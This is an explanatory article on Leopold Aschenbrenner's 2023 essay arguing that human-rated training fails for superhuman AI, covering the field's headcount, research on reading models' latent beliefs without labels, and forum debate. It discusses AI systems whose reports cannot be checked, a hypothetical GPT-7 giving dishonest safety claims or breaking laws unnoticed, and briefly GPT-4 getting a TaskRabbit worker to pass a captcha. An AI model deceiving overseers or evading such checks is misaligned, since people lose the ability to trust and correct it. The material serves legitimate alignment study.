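# Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment": the essay and its reception

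## The essay and the problem it addresses

Leopold Aschenbrenner published the essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* on his blog, For Our Posterity, on 29 March 2023. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, and alignment, meaning getting an AI system to do what its operators intend. Aschenbrenner argued that existing alignment methods would fail on systems more capable than humans, that very few people were working seriously on replacements, and that a large, well-funded effort in machine learning could find them.

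Aschenbrenner posted the essay the same day to the EA Forum under the username leopold. The forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The essay also appeared on LessWrong, a forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. At the end, Aschenbrenner thanked Collin Burns, a machine-learning researcher, for years of discussion and for help with the writing, and added that the opinions were not Burns's. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had commented on a draft.

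Aschenbrenner was then in his early twenties and came to AI from economics. According to Goldman's (2025) profile in *Fortune*, he was born in Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated at the top of his class at 19. He researched economic growth at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, then joined the FTX Future Fund, a charity that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried financed. The fund collapsed along with Bankman-Fried's exchange in November 2022.

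OpenAI hired Aschenbrenner later in 2023. The timing matters a little because he passes judgement on OpenAI's alignment staff in the essay. No published account seems to give the month, but on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 he agreed that he had belonged to the initial "superalignment" team, which OpenAI announced in July 2023. He also said that he was "right before my cliff" when the company fired him in April 2024. A cliff is the date, usually a year after hiring, when an employee's first shares vest. That would put his start in April 2023 or later, so he very probably wrote the essay as an outsider. It also reads like an outsider's work, since he qualified his remarks about OpenAI with "from my understanding" and offered rough guesses at the staffing of other companies.

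The essay was well timed. ChatGPT was four months old, and GPT-4, a much stronger model, was two weeks old. In *Want to win the AGI race?*, posted the same day, Aschenbrenner recalled that nobody had paid attention to AI six months earlier and listed what had changed. The strange behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, had reached the front page of the New York Times. US senators were worried, and economists at Yale were calling for $100 billion a year for AI safety. People were also alarmed that GPT-4 had used a worker from TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website, to get past a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. Soon afterwards, in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, he described a debate with two loud camps, one wanting to shut AI development down and the other wanting to just go for it, and he thought both positions untenable.

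### Why human judgement runs out

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using an enormous body of writing. The resulting model can plausibly continue almost any passage and contains a lot of knowledge, but it is not yet a good assistant. In 2023, the leading developers relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn such models into assistants. In RLHF, people compare or rate the model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. They then train the original model further to give answers that the second model scores highly.

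Aschenbrenner thought RLHF worked pretty well on the models of the time. He guessed that Microsoft had not used it on Sydney, which would explain a lot about Sydney's behavior. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, he wrote that he would think "we're totally fine" if he expected RLHF to keep working on superhuman systems.

Aschenbrenner did not expect RLHF to keep working as AI systems grew more capable, because it depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Once systems overtake people at a task, they will produce work too complicated for any rater to follow, and a high rating will show only that the work looked good to someone who did not fully understand it. Training can discourage only the conduct that somebody catches and marks down, so a developer who cannot reliably detect bad behaviour cannot reliably prevent it. Aschenbrenner, who gave Burns some of the credit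 for this formulation, called the task of aligning systems beyond this point "scalable alignment", because it requires methods that still work as systems grow more capable.

Aschenbrenner did not think that having a model do some of the rating solved the problem. Anthropic was already doing this with Constitutional AI, in which a model helps judge whether answers are harmful. Aschenbrenner argued in a footnote that the judging model learned its standards through training that people supervised, so the technique only moves the weak point. He made the same argument a year later on the Dwarkesh Podcast, saying that the job of OpenAI's superalignment team had been to find the successor to RLHF, because human raters would be unable to evaluate something like a million lines of complex code.

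The argument is that developers could not tell whether a superhuman system behaves well where nobody can check its work, at least with the methods used to train it. It does not show that the system would behave badly there. A model that learned to be honest on questions people can judge might stay honest on the rest.

The argument applies only to tasks where checking a piece of work takes about as much understanding as producing it. Checking is often far easier, even when machines outperform people. A chess player who has no hope of beating a computer can still recognize checkmate, and software can verify a formal proof no matter who wrote it. How many important tasks are as hard to check as to do is an open question, and much depends on the answer. Aschenbrenner did not try to answer it in general, but gave two examples, both about an imaginary future model he called GPT-7.

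### Two problems with GPT-7

In the first example, GPT-7 is becoming superhuman at many tasks and has access to the internet and software tools. A business owner wants it to help run the company. GPT-7 produces a very complicated series of actions, with code to carry them out, and the owner wants to know whether the plan would break any laws.

A lawyer who checked each step separately could still miss that the plan was illegal, because legality can depend on what the steps do in combination, and here the consequences are more than any person can trace. RLHF doesn't help, because the raters who trained GPT-7 were in the same position as the owner. They could reward plans that looked lawful, but some of those plans would have broken the law in ways that no rater noticed.

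Aschenbrenner liked this case because it is ordinary. A reader who thinks talk of human extinction is crazy can still see that a company should not hand its affairs to a system that might be committing crimes on its behalf. He also used the case to distinguish scalable alignment from the safety work that got most of the attention in 2023, which he summed up as preventing ChatGPT from saying bad words, something a person can recognise.

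In the other example, which he said he particularly cared about, GPT-7 is becoming superhuman at AI research and designs a more advanced AI system. The design runs to hundreds of thousands of lines of code and relies on ideas well beyond the state of the art. GPT-7 also provides a method that, according to GPT-7, will keep the new system safe. Both the design and the method are far beyond what the human researchers can evaluate, but they have to decide whether to build the system.

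They could ask GPT-7 whether the safety method will work, but the answer is useful only if GPT-7 is honest, and Aschenbrenner pointed out that nobody had a way to establish that. A mistake here would also be much more serious than one about the business plan. An unlawful business plan would do damage but probably be discovered, whereas a mistake about the successor would put an untrustworthy system in charge of whatever comes next, quite possibly including the design of its own successor. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner wrote that he expected most of the serious danger to come from these later systems and fairly little from GPT-7.

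Aschenbrenner's second example was a thought experiment in March 2023, but by September 2026 companies were planning for that situation, although nobody had a settled answer to it. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described language models that already operate computers, work with people and with one another, and carry out research projects. Three days later Paul Christiano, who had once led OpenAI's alignment team, joined the board of the nonprofit behind the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that OpenAI had predicted it might have the capabilities to automate AI research fully within 18 months. His own forecast ranged from several months to several years. He also cited "the continued difficulty of alignment" among his reasons for seeing a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control in the very near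 term.

### Why the essay sets the paperclips aside

Many readers in 2023 would have known AI risk through a different story, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. A company gives a powerful AI the goal of making paperclips, and the AI pursues it so single-mindedly that it turns the whole world into a paperclip factory. The usual moral is that people must be extremely careful what they ask for. On this view, alignment means writing down a goal, or "utility function", that captures everything humans value.

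Aschenbrenner thought the story was no longer useful. He saw the challenge as getting AI systems "to reliably do whatever a human operator tells them to do". By this definition, if a user wants to maximise paperclip production, an aligned system does so. The question about the law in the business example also fits, because the owner wants to stay within the law and needs a system that will comply with it.

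He added in another footnote that the paperclip story makes the problem look too easy. The story assumes that developers can give an AI a goal. What they choose is a measure of performance, and training produces some system that does well on it, for reasons nobody can see from outside. Aschenbrenner compared this with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction and produced creatures that like sex and sugar. Those tastes helped humans reproduce in the conditions that shaped them, but they don't reliably do so in a world with contraception and cheap sweets.

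Aschenbrenner attributed the outdated picture to both Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which was not quite fair to Yudkowsky. A LessWrong reader of *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* quoted an older account in which nobody chose paperclips as the AI's goal. Its makers' attempt to shape it fails in some way, and it ends up with the goal of producing a particular arrangement of matter that happens to resemble tiny paperclips. Aschenbrenner's footnote raises a similar worry.

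The narrow definition makes the technical problem much clearer but leaves out what happens when someone uses an obedient AI to do harm. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that misuse was a real problem and said he was especially worried about global authoritarianism. He argued that societies already deal with companies and people whose aims conflict with everyone else's, and could continue to do so if everyone had powerful AI, with "police AIs" making sure that other systems obey the law. This would work only if the police AIs did as they were told, so it depends on solving the original alignment problem. It also assumes that powerful AI will be widely shared, which he gave little reason to expect.

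### The companion post

The second post of 29 March, titled "Want to win the AGI race? Solve alignment," went up on the EA Forum 53 minutes after the first. Aschenbrenner addressed it to people who are unmoved by warnings about safety. Some of them want to beat China to AGI, and others just want to build amazing products. He thought both groups should want far more spent on alignment, because they would not be able to use what they built unless it was aligned.

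Aschenbrenner assumed that society cares a great deal about safety. He reasoned that no company would be allowed to deploy a system with a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity, or even one widely believed to carry that risk. He expected pressure from the press, governments, the national security establishment, and companies' own employees and boards. He compared deploying such a system to submitting a drug with the same risk to the US Food and Drug Administration.

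Aschenbrenner answered the objection that hardly anyone in power was taking the danger seriously by pointing to covid. In February 2020 he had despaired at the general indifference to the virus, and a few weeks later America was in lockdown. He expected the response to AGI to be just as sudden and clumsy ("a dumpster-fire"), but he thought the clumsiness might make things harder for developers, since a frightened public could easily be too cautious.

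From this Aschenbrenner concluded that alignment could become the "binding constraint" on AGI. The phrase comes from economics and refers to whichever limit actually holds things back at a given moment, so that relaxing any other limit achieves nothing. A company in that position gains little from a more powerful model, and a great deal from a convincing demonstration that the model it has is safe. The demonstration would have to be clear enough for broad agreement, because people who ask whether a superhuman system will go haywire are not going to accept "probably not". Extinction need not come into it either: a GPT-7 that cannot be trusted to obey the law will not be running much of the economy. And Aschenbrenner did not need to be sure of any of this. If public resistance turned out to be a serious barrier in only half of the possible futures, he noted, a solution would still be enormously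 valuable commercially. (He wondered whether companies would then start to keep their alignment methods secret from one another.)

Aschenbrenner believed that AGI might push economic growth above 30 per cent a year and give whoever had it first a decisive advantage, and he did not want the Chinese government to get there first. He thought that China was a few years behind and that American restrictions on chip exports might slow it further. But he worried that the United States would waste its lead because American companies would build AGI, fail to show that it was safe, and then have to wait while China caught up. Several readers disliked this way of making the case.

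The reasoning depends on his unexamined assumption that the public and the authorities would hold American developers back more than Chinese ones. If both countries were equally cautious, unsolved alignment would delay both without changing which was ahead.

There is also a gap between the two posts, because public pressure of the kind Aschenbrenner described falls on deployment, when a company wants to sell a system or otherwise put it to use. The researchers must decide whether to build GPT-7's successor before they have released anything, when the public may not know there is anything to object to.

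## Why Aschenbrenner thought the field was off track and the problem solvable

Aschenbrenner once assumed that plenty of people were working on AGI safety, because everyone he followed online seemed worried about it and effective altruists seemed to have made it their main cause. After seeing the field up close, he concluded that it was tiny and that hardly anyone in it was working directly on how to align systems that people cannot supervise.

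### The headcount

In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Aschenbrenner estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers, which he called a generous count, and 100,000 or more people working on machine learning. He rounded the ratio to 300 machine learning researchers for every alignment researcher.

The ratio was better inside the companies building the most advanced models. About 7 of OpenAI's roughly 400 staff worked on scalable alignment, or one in 57. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner guessed at 10 to 20 people out of more than 1,000 at DeepMind, almost nobody at Google Brain (Google's other AI laboratory at the time), and 20 to 30 out of somewhat more than 100 at Anthropic, including those working on interpretability. By these guesses, the four laboratories had fewer than 60 such researchers in total. He added that OpenAI's seven were not its "most legendary" researchers, but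 he blamed a shortage of candidates and believed the company would gladly have hired more.

The figure of 300 came from a 2022 EA Forum post. Its author guessed how many full-time technical researchers each organisation in the field had and arrived at a total of 277, with a range of 99 to 558. The largest entry was for 80 people who contributed to a technical discussion site but worked at none of the listed organisations, and some of them were students or trainees. The same author's update, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimated that the technical field had the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff.

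The comparison is lopsided because the 300 work full-time on existential risk from AI, while the 100,000 include anyone in machine learning, whether or not their work brings AGI closer. According to the 2022 post, far fewer than 100,000 people push the state of the art forward.

Aschenbrenner also cited 30,000 attendees at the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) to show the size of the field. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022), an annual survey from Stanford University, gives 29,540, but notes in a footnote that ICML used session visitors as a stand-in for attendees. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2025) says the spike in attendance was likely due to the conference being held online that year. About 6,000 people apparently registered for ICML in Baltimore the following summer, according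 to *Themes from ICML 2022* (2022), an attendee's blog post.

So 30,000 was a poor number to use, but his point still holds. Even 6,000 is 20 times 300, and if only a tenth of his 100,000 were advancing AI capabilities, the ratio would still be about 33 to one.

### Five lines of research

Aschenbrenner wrote that reading the research had affected him more than the numbers had. He found very little work that addressed the core of the problem and came with a plan for solving it in under five years. His review, which he called stylised and incomplete, covered five kinds of work.

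Two of them were theoretical. Paul Christiano, whom Aschenbrenner considered the field's most respected researcher, had left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, where he was studying "heuristic arguments", a mathematical approach to explaining why a neural network behaves as it does without a full proof. Aschenbrenner described this as "trying to solve alignment via galaxy-brained math proofs". He doubted it would work because progress in deep learning had nearly always come from experiment and from what he called dumb hacks. One of his examples was the skip connection, which adds a layer's input back to its output. This small change makes very deep networks much easier to train. He expected the same kind of tinkering to solve alignment, although he thought alignment would need more conceptual work than capabilities research had.

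He was even more sceptical of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, and of independent researchers with a similar approach. They worked on abstract questions such as decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. He did not believe anyone could solve alignment without working with real machine-learning systems.

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network's internal computations, does study real systems. Aschenbrenner credited Chris Olah, its best-known researcher, with some interesting findings, but doubted that anyone would understand a model like GPT-7 well enough in time. He compared the work to doing particle physics to secure a nuclear reactor that somebody is about to switch on. He said of RLHF only that people working on it widely acknowledged it would probably fail on superhuman models.

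That left the plan that the leading companies actually had, which he called "RLHF++" or scalable oversight. They would push methods like RLHF as far as those would go, then use AI assistants to help people supervise more capable models. As AGI approached, they would put barely aligned systems to work on alignment research itself. He mainly had OpenAI's plan in mind and thought Anthropic's was broadly similar. He considered it the closest thing to a plausible plan and liked its reliance on repeated experiment, but he also found it embarrassing that nobody had anything better, and he made four objections:

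- The plan was unambitious. It amounted to improvising and hoping for the best, which should be "Plan B or Plan E".
- It might well fail. He expected it to solve the easier problems and to be enough in many possible futures, but not in all of them.
- It made unclear assumptions about the last stage before superhuman AI. Once AI could automate AI research, he thought the step from human-level to vastly superhuman systems could take less than a year. AI researchers might fit many years of work into that time, but alignment research would still have to wait for the humans in the loop, while capabilities research might not.
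- It could end in ambiguity. He imagined a company that had fixed every failure it found, only to see each new model fail in some stranger way. The company would have to gamble on deploying the next one or hold back a system that might be perfectly safe, perhaps letting China get ahead.

Aschenbrenner's review of the field depends heavily on the five-year standard. In a footnote he said he was much more uncertain about when AGI would arrive than most people in the debate, and that he leaned towards AI automating about 90 per cent of work rather than all of it. If AGI is decades away, interpretability has time to mature and the companies have time to iterate, so only his criticism of the theorists still applies fully. He was glad that all of this work was going on, especially interpretability, in case AGI took longer, but he complained that nobody had a good plan if it came soon.

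The worry about ambiguity also applies to the research he preferred. A company that relied on experiments with current models would still have to decide how far to trust the results for the next model.

### Grounds for optimism

Aschenbrenner said he was not a doomer. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning extinction or something similarly bad, at about 5 per cent over the next 20 years, which he still thought incredibly high. The estimate includes the possibility that nobody builds AGI in that time, so it understates how dangerous he thought AGI would be. If he had put the chance of AGI within 20 years at 50 per cent, his estimate would imply a risk of about 10 per cent once it was built.

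Aschenbrenner argued that the field's failure to align AGI was "~zero evidence" that alignment could not be done, because the effort put into it so far would not have been enough to build GPT-4, let alone AGI. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers difficulty from past failure, but it gives no reason to expect success. The comparison also leaves out that GPT-4's builders could measure at every step how well their model predicted text, whereas nobody had a comparable measure of whether a model is honest about things people cannot check.

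Aschenbrenner thought the problem was solvable partly because alignment was becoming "real science". Researchers could now experiment on capable models, whereas five years earlier they had relied much more on thought experiments. This also made it possible to recruit from the rest of machine learning, so the 100,000 people who made alignment look neglected by comparison were also potential recruits. He expected society to recognize the danger as abruptly as it had with covid, which would make recruiting easier.

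Aschenbrenner also drew on the pandemic for his remedy, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American government's programme to develop and manufacture covid vaccines quickly. He compared existing support for alignment to giving a few grants to random laboratories for basic vaccine science. He wanted the world's best machine-learning researchers working on the problem, in billion-dollar projects on the scale of Warp Speed, the moon landing or OpenAI's GPT-4 team. In a footnote he suggested billion-dollar prizes as an alternative. He did not say who should fund or run such a project, and he left his own research ideas for another time.

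The people running Warp Speed could tell whether it was succeeding because clinical trials showed how many vaccinated people fell ill. An alignment project has no such trial because, as Aschenbrenner argued, people won't be able to judge the output of the systems that matter. Money would help only if researchers could design experiments on today's models that resemble the future problem closely enough. Aschenbrenner named one paper as an example of how to do this.

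### Reading a model's beliefs

The paper, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), describes a way to find out whether a language model represents a statement as true, without asking the model or supplying any correct answers. Its lead author, Collin Burns, also helped Aschenbrenner with the essay. The researchers in the GPT-7 example would need something like this method to tell whether GPT-7's safety claims are honest.

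The method starts with yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" The researchers write each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and run both versions through the model. They record its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing the text. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version, so that the final word does not reveal which version is which.

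Next they train a probe, a very simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a number between 0 and 1. They interpret the number as the probability that the statement is true. If p⁺ is the probe's output for the "Yes" version and p⁻ its output for the "No" version, training looks for the weights that make this quantity as small as possible on average:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

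The first part penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1, since exactly one of the two statements is true. A probe could avoid this penalty by always answering 0.5, so the second part penalises uncertainty. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total penalty of 0.01, outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and the contradictory pair 0.9 and 0.8 gives 1.13. The formula does not identify which of the two groups of answers is the true one, so Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and kept the better result.

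The probe averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy across five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly gave 67.2 per cent, after a correction for their bias towards particular answers, and a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7 per cent. Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy when it was asked directly fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

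This suggests that the model internally represented correct answers that it did not output. But Burns and colleagues noticed that a series of correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. They did not test the probe on a model that was actively lying, because they knew of no way to set up such a test.

Aschenbrenner was more excited by the approach than by this result. The researchers had picked a method that might work on superhuman systems, because it does not depend on human judgement, and had then tried it on existing models. The work also had some connection to the theoretical research he doubted. Burns and colleagues studied experimentally a problem very similar to "eliciting latent knowledge", which Christiano and his colleagues had posed as a worst-case theoretical puzzle.

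### Bananas and sheds

Burns and colleagues assumed that few features of a model besides truth would satisfy their consistency test. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy it perfectly. Suppose a probe outputs 1 for the "Yes" version and 0 for the "No" version of any question that contains the letter z, and the reverse for any other question. The two outputs always add up to 1 and are never close to 0.5, so the penalty is zero even though the probe does not detect truth.

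The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a model classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many had learned to tell the two words apart perfectly.

In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character called Alice's opinion of the film, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the reviewer's. Farquhar and colleagues admitted that the probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched. In another version, Alice disliked capitalism and always gave wrong answers about companies. Almost half the probes matched her wrong answers, although they differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

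Burns had argued that a model would contain few enough truth-like features for researchers to list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues thought there would be many, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. This disagreement matters most for superhuman systems. One feature might track the model's own estimate of what is true, and another what a well-informed person would say. The two would agree on every question people can check.

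### Label-free training in 2025 and 2026

Researchers first tried to repair the probe. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed sorting the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately, so that distractions like the banana would cancel out. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) made a larger advance in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Most of the team, which included Burns, worked at Anthropic.

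Their method has a model label a whole set of examples, without using a probe, and searches for the labels that fit together best. In a good set, the model can confidently predict each label from all the others, and there are no plain contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked correct. The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight, then adds and revises labels one at a time. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

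| Task | 2022 probe | Labels from the new method | Labels supplied by people or answer keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

Wen and colleagues also tried a task that models do much better than people: guessing which of two blog posts was written by a man. Human annotators were right 60 per cent of the time and the method about 80 per cent, as good as training on the true answers. The team then trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model trained without human labels. On average, it scored as well as an assistant trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code.

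These results are much better than the 2022 probe's, and they come from realistic tasks. But the method can only bring out concepts that already come naturally to the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for the successes, in which methods of this kind favour the set of answers that is most likely under the pretrained model. The explanation doesn't imply that this set is true. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), the same method predicted survey opinions as well as human labels did, scoring 71.7 per cent against 71.2 on one dataset. This is useful, but it also shows that a coherent set of answers can express a point of view.

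Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of label-free methods and methods that train on easy problems with the aim of doing well on hard ones. They did not test Wen and colleagues' method, but they included a less computationally demanding one that produces labels of similar accuracy. When a character in the prompt endorsed one of two solutions to a maths problem, the performance of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. They also assigned about as much confidence to political opinions as to arithmetic. No technique, including new ones the researchers designed for these tests, performed reliably on all of them.

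Probes trained on correct answers have a related weakness. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe can fail even when the truth can still be read from the activations. If the model was following instructions about what to answer in every training example, the probe cannot tell the truth from the prescribed answer.

Canavan and colleagues worried most that such failures could go undetected. Researchers know that a method picked up on politics instead of truth only because they have the right answers to compare it with, and the method is meant for cases where nobody has them. Canavan and colleagues gave the example of using it to catch an AI that breaks the law in ways people would not notice, which is almost exactly the problem Aschenbrenner's business owner faces.

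## How readers on the EA Forum and LessWrong answered

On the EA Forum, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* had a vote score of about 330 and 66 comments. The earliest readers mostly liked it. Sanjay called it "some of the finest writing I've seen on AI alignment", because a non-technical reader could follow its technical material and because Aschenbrenner took a stance instead of hedging. On 10 April 2023 the moderator Lizka curated the post, which gave it a prominent place on the forum. Lizka thought the core message was important and liked that Aschenbrenner made specific claims that people could disagree with. The essay also became a reading for the governance course of AI Safety Fundamentals, a programme of introductory courses, and TYPE III AUDIO produced a narration of it.

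Curation also drew critics. The highest-scoring comment, a long objection from Geoffrey Miller, appeared the next day, and several others followed within a week. Aschenbrenner does not seem to have replied to any of them, so other readers defended the essay.

The reception on LessWrong was apparently cooler. A reader called Phib thanked Lizka for curating the essay and said it had made a real impression, but after looking at the LessWrong discussion, where people called it frustrating and unfair to other researchers, Phib no longer knew what to think. One LessWrong reader strongly endorsed both the essay's tone and its message. Others objected that Aschenbrenner had done little to support his optimism. Amalthea downvoted the essay for using "Alignment is a solvable problem" as a heading without strong evidence for it.

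### Can alignment be solved at all?

Another LessWrong reader, Stephen Fowler, replied to Amalthea that there was no evidence that alignment is solvable. Aschenbrenner had written that the field's failure so far was almost no evidence that alignment is unsolvable. Both could be right, in which case the field's record doesn't show whether alignment is solvable, and the disagreement is about who has the burden of proof.

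Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, agreed with about 80 per cent of the essay but thought alignment was probably impossible even in principle, and he put the burden of proof on the optimists. He argued that people's values are diverse and often ideological, and that individuals, companies and nations have conflicting interests. He did not think anyone could dismiss these conflicts by appealing to what humanity would want if it were wiser. Other animals have interests too, he added, citing 65,000 vertebrate species and more than a million invertebrate ones. He saw no reason to expect that an AI could be aligned with all these interests at once.

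Miller also worried that the belief that alignment could be solved encouraged companies to press ahead and gave politicians and the public the impression that clever people were handling the problem. It might even lead China to assume that it could copy an American solution later. He wanted effective altruists to become more pessimistic about alignment and more optimistic about stopping AI development, since 8 billion people ought to be able to restrain 100,000 or so researchers and entrepreneurs.

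A reader called yefreitor conceded that nobody could align an AI with the collective interest of all sentient beings, and suspected that the idea did not even make sense. But yefreitor saw no need to aim so high. A superintelligence that followed the will of almost any psychologically normal person would be an acceptable outcome for humans, and one that followed somebody even slightly benevolent would probably improve on the present, especially for the very poor. (Animals were at more risk, though yefreitor pointed out that their current situation is also much worse.)

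This is close to Aschenbrenner's own definition of alignment. Miller's argument doesn't apply to that definition, because a system could obey one person perfectly even in a world where everyone disagrees. But yefreitor's answer turns an impossible technical problem into a political one, since somebody has to be the person the system obeys. A commenter called Pato pressed Aschenbrenner on this, asking what he would have an aligned AGI do, how it would interpret the request, and why he was so sure that other alignment researchers would ask for the same thing. Riccardo wondered whether people who already struggle with powerful tools should get a genie.

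Jobst Heitzig found a different gap in the obedience definition. He thought that if designers want an AI to carry out instructions, they should make it "satisfice", that is, perform a task to the requested standard and no better. When another reader compared this to a service contract, Heitzig replied that he wanted a maximum as well as a minimum. Such contracts usually set only a minimum, he explained, so an AI could meet one and still pursue the task without limit.

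Mo Putera thought people in the dispute were talking past each other because they had conflated two questions: whether anybody can aim a superintelligence at anything at all, and whether it can be aligned with human values. Putera said people at MIRI found the first question harder and people like Miller the second. Miller replied that he suspected both would be surprisingly hard, and that AI research should pause, for centuries if necessary, until there was a lot more progress on them.

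Greg Colbourn doubted even yefreitor's modest version. He wanted a global moratorium on AGI development that same year, because he thought alignment with even a single person might be impossible unless it was mathematically watertight, and he expected "all the doom" to flow through any remaining gaps. In another exchange he imagined a superintelligence that carries out a million requests safely and destroys the world on the next one. The arithmetic supports his concern if failures are independent, since a system that goes disastrously wrong on one request in a million has about a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once in a million requests. But his argument also assumes that every such failure would be beyond repair, which is plausible for a system that can overpower everyone and much less so for the weaker ones that would come before it.

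A LessWrong reader raised a similar worry, that a method proven to work on one generation of AI might fail on the next, more capable one, and that people would eventually be unable to prove that any method worked. Someone replied that people could use the last system they had aligned to stop anyone from building a stronger one. That might work, but it requires a system powerful enough to enforce a worldwide ban and a government or someone else willing to use it that way.

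Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering in the far future, thought that human control might last for several generations of AI and eventually fail. He compared AI developers to our fish ancestors. Each generation of their descendants was much like the last and might have said that it had passed on its goals, yet people now care about national prestige and the worship of Jesus. Tomasik granted that engineers might find ways to reduce this drift in goals, but he doubted that societies would cooperate well enough to use them. His argument is relevant to Aschenbrenner's example of GPT-7 designing its own successor. It is also a problem for the plan a reader called Merallis proposed that September, in which people align a basic system, that system aligns a slightly better one, and so on, because small errors at each step could all push in the same direction.

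### Was the review of the field fair?

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, thought Aschenbrenner was at least as confused about the difficulties as the average researcher he was criticising. Kulveit posted this on LessWrong, copied it to the EA Forum, and told Lizka that curating the essay was a bad decision. He accused Aschenbrenner of "strawmanning" almost everyone and of relying on having seen the field up close instead of engaging with existing arguments. He also disliked the phrase "real science", which he thought had emotional force but no clear meaning. He thought Aschenbrenner was trying to persuade more than explain, and that curating the essay signalled approval of this.

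Kulveit also asked how far status had influenced the moderators. He doubted that they would have curated the post if a newcomer had announced that everyone in AI safety was working on the wrong things, and that the answer was to throw money at the problem and do something very like ordinary machine-learning research. Lizka had already disclosed knowing Aschenbrenner, and did not think it had affected the decision. Lizka's announcement scored 35 and Kulveit's objection 34, which suggests that readers were evenly divided.

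Kulveit had a point about tone, since "galaxy-brained math proofs" is a caricature of Christiano's work and Aschenbrenner gave MIRI two sentences. But Aschenbrenner credited the companies' plan with real advantages before he criticised it. Evan Gaensbauer singled out the essay for explaining what was wrong with each approach, when others making the same case had simply called nearly everyone in the field insane. He complained, though, that its objections to the companies' plan applied to any approach. In his view, every approach might fail, rests on untested assumptions about the final stretch before AGI, and could leave people unsure whether it had worked.

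A LessWrong reader corrected Aschenbrenner's remarks about MIRI, which might suggest that its researchers had expected decision theory to align deep-learning systems. The reader understood their earlier research as an attempt to produce a different kind of AI that would be easier to align, and quoted a 2019 talk in which Christiano described MIRI's outlook in much the same way. This explanation makes the work look more sensible, though it would still help little if AGI came from deep learning, as Aschenbrenner expected.

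Jonas Hallgren gave the fullest defence of theory, although he agreed that the field was not on track and put his own estimate of doom at around 20 per cent. He denied that most of the 300 researchers were doing blue-sky work, and said that Christiano also gets feedback from the real world, by telling detailed stories about how an AI system might develop and looking for the point where they go wrong. Hallgren compared this to overfishing, where people could see from what was already happening, without running an experiment, that those who share a fishery tend to exhaust it. He thought that John Wentworth, another theorist, worked in a similar way, and that this line of research had produced few predictions because it is hard to define an agent. He said that researchers who put the wrong definition into mathematics too early could get stuck with it.

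The analogy is weak because people could study many exhausted fisheries, while no superhuman AI existed to study. Hallgren's practical advice is more convincing. He says newcomers should learn why the existing research exists before replacing it, or they will spend years rediscovering it.

Jack Malde complained that Aschenbrenner had not mentioned inverse reinforcement learning, the approach that Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, recommends in his book *Human Compatible*. In this approach, the system watches people and tries to infer what they want, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it learns to obtain a reward that developers specify. Russell proposes building a system whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences and which starts out uncertain what they are. Malde thought this avoided the problem of supervising a superhuman system, because the system would learn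 by watching people and, while still uncertain, would have a reason to ask permission.

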